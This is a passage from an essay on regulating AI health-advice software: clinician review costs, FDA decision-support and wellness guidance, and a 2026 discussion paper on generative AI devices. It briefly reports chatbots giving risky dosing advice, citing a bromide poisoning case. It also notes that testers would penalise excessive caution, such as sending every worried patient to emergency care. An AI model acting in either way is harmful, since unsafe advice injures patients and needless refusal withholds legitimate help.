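As an invented example, suppose reviewers catch half of all harmful suggestions and spend two minutes on each review. If one insulin suggestion in 50 would cause harm, they prevent one harm for every 100 reviews, or a little over three hours of work. If one walking suggestion in 500 would cause harm, preventing one takes 1,000 reviews, or about 33 hours. The insulin harms can also be more serious, since severe low blood sugar during the night can be fatal and most injuries from walking heal.

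Delay also does harm. In the voice assistant trial, patients in standard care spent weeks on too little insulin because their doses rarely changed. The trial suggests a sensible compromise, in which clinicians approve the rules and a program applies them. When a patient reported low glucose, the program reduced the dose automatically. Written rules are easier to approve than a neural network because a clinician can read them and work out what they would do in an unusual case.

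For diet and exercise, a clinician could instead review the patient once at the start. A ten-minute conversation about falls, foot ulcers, chest pain, pregnancy, eating disorders and medicines would identify most people for whom a walking or diet plan might be dangerous. Everyone else could then receive suggestions directly, within agreed limits, until their health changed. The app would have to ask about such changes from time to time, because a watch cannot detect some of them, such as a new prescription.

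Some advice already goes straight to users. In 2024 the diabetes technology company Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature analyses users' data and gives personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it did not have to submit the feature to the FDA first, according to MedTech Dive. Skipping that step seems reasonable for a suggestion to take a walk after lunch, but it would be much harder to defend for a suggestion to change an insulin dose, and the American rules treat the two very differently.

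### When advice software is a medical device

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on wellness products without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner at the time presented both revisions as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The FDA issued a corrected version of the decision-support guidance on 29 January. Neither guidance document is legally binding, but they show developers how the FDA interprets the law.

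Under that law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from sensors.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians normally discuss, such as a blood pressure reading or a published guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing their judgement.
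4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

GlyTwin would fail at least three of these. It analyses readings from a continuous glucose sensor, which the FDA counts as a pattern, whereas it treats a single laboratory glucose result as ordinary medical information. Its intended users include patients, and they have to decide quickly. One of the FDA's examples of a medical device is a very similar program, which calculates a diabetic patient's bolus from carbohydrate intake, pre-meal glucose and expected activity. Sending GlyTwin's suggestions to a doctor first would not avoid regulation, because the software would still be analysing sensor data.

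Lenatti's target values are more likely to meet the conditions if only doctors see them. Their inputs are routine measurements, and nobody has to act within minutes. But a search that returns only the nearest counterfactual could fail the third condition, because the FDA wants software to offer options and not a specific directive. The FDA allows a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, whereas this search returns one because it discards the alternatives. A tool that showed the doctor several possible changes would fit the rules better and would probably be more useful.

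The FDA would probably not enforce device requirements for a heart-risk calculator meant for doctors. For example, it does not intend to enforce them for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would for a version that predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

To satisfy the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. They should also identify missing inputs and say how the software's recommendation relates to the individual patient. A doctor could receive all of this information about PREDICT and still conclude that the tablets were harmful, so the developers would also need to explain that the medication input does not estimate the effect of treatment. The guidance does advise against basing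 recommendations on inputs that omit material information, and a missing history of high blood pressure might count as such an omission.

### Why advice to patients is different

The exemption is only for software that advises professionals. If the same calculator gave the same recommendations to patients, FDA would consider it a device. The fourth condition helps explain why. A doctor can compare a recommendation with guidelines, the patient's record and past experience, but most patients can't. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the same concern in a newer FDA paper, that people with limited expertise may not recognise an error.

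Not every device needs approval before sale. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software, and it leaves many lifestyle products alone under a separate policy. That policy, *General Wellness* (2026), allows products to promote exercise, sleep, healthy eating and weight management. They may mention certain diseases in cautious terms, such as saying that physical activity "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure". They may not provide outputs that people use to make treatment decisions such as medication dosing.

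Lee and colleagues' wearable coach would probably qualify as a wellness product if it kept to steps, sleep and fitness. Its optional test for insulin resistance could be a problem, because sensor-based wellness products are not allowed to refer to clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds. A version of CHARIOT would go well beyond wellness if it told a patient that blood pressure tablets would lower her ten-year risk of heart disease from 17% to 11%.

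The policy covers only low-risk products, but the FDA assesses risk mainly by the technology. It considers whether the product pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or uses something hazardous such as a laser or radiation. An app that recommends walking 3,000 more steps a day does none of these, so it counts as low-risk even when the user has a diabetic foot ulcer. Another of the FDA's examples is software that records what people eat and alerts them, or their relatives, to unhealthy eating. These alerts could help many people lose weight, but they could also make an eating disorder worse.

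This is a defensible way to regulate, since the FDA can't examine every step counter and most people can walk more without medical advice. But it leaves developers to identify vulnerable users. The FDA states that including a product in the policy does not establish that it is safe or effective. Patients may not realise this when they see a recommendation next to their heart rate and a precise estimate of how much younger it will make them.

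### Rules for chatbots

Chatbots don't fit neatly into these categories, because one conversation can move from general information to a recommendation about a dose. On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the paper, makes clear that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. The deadline for comments was 19 October, and patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of them, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

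The FDA's discussion paper proposes to judge each function of a device by how independently it acts and how bad the consequences would be if its output were wrong. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by the consultancy Innolitics, gives some of the paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advising on how to adjust basal insulin ranks high, although in both cases the software only provides information and the patient acts on it. Advice to walk after lunch would likewise rank far below advice to take a larger bolus. This scale is a better basis for deciding what needs review than whether a product has a needle.

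Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a recommendation count as less directive. This would close a loophole, since a developer could otherwise attach that sentence to any dose. The proposed tests also cover several of the failures described above, including missed contraindications, doses that ignore kidney function, and conversations that drift beyond the device's intended purpose. Testers would also mark a device down for excessive caution, because sending every worried patient to an emergency department does harm.

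The FDA has already cleared at least one product that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. UpDoc received clearance in December 2025, and Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. As in the voice assistant trial, the conversation can adapt to the patient without changing the rules that determine the advice. *Show Me How* separates these roles less strictly, because its language model can add exercises and meals that the risk model never assessed.

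The most contentious proposal is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For example, independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations, and developers could repeat their safety tests whenever the underlying model changed. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours the proposal, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of the software on one group of people.

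Monitoring could catch uncommon harms that small trials are likely to miss, but only if somebody connects the harm with the advice. If a patient has severe low blood sugar at night, her doctor may blame the dinner or the dose without learning that an app recommended it. Developers would need to keep each recommendation and the information it was based on, and ask users what happened next. In the bromide case, the doctors identified the poison but could not establish what the chatbot had told their patient.
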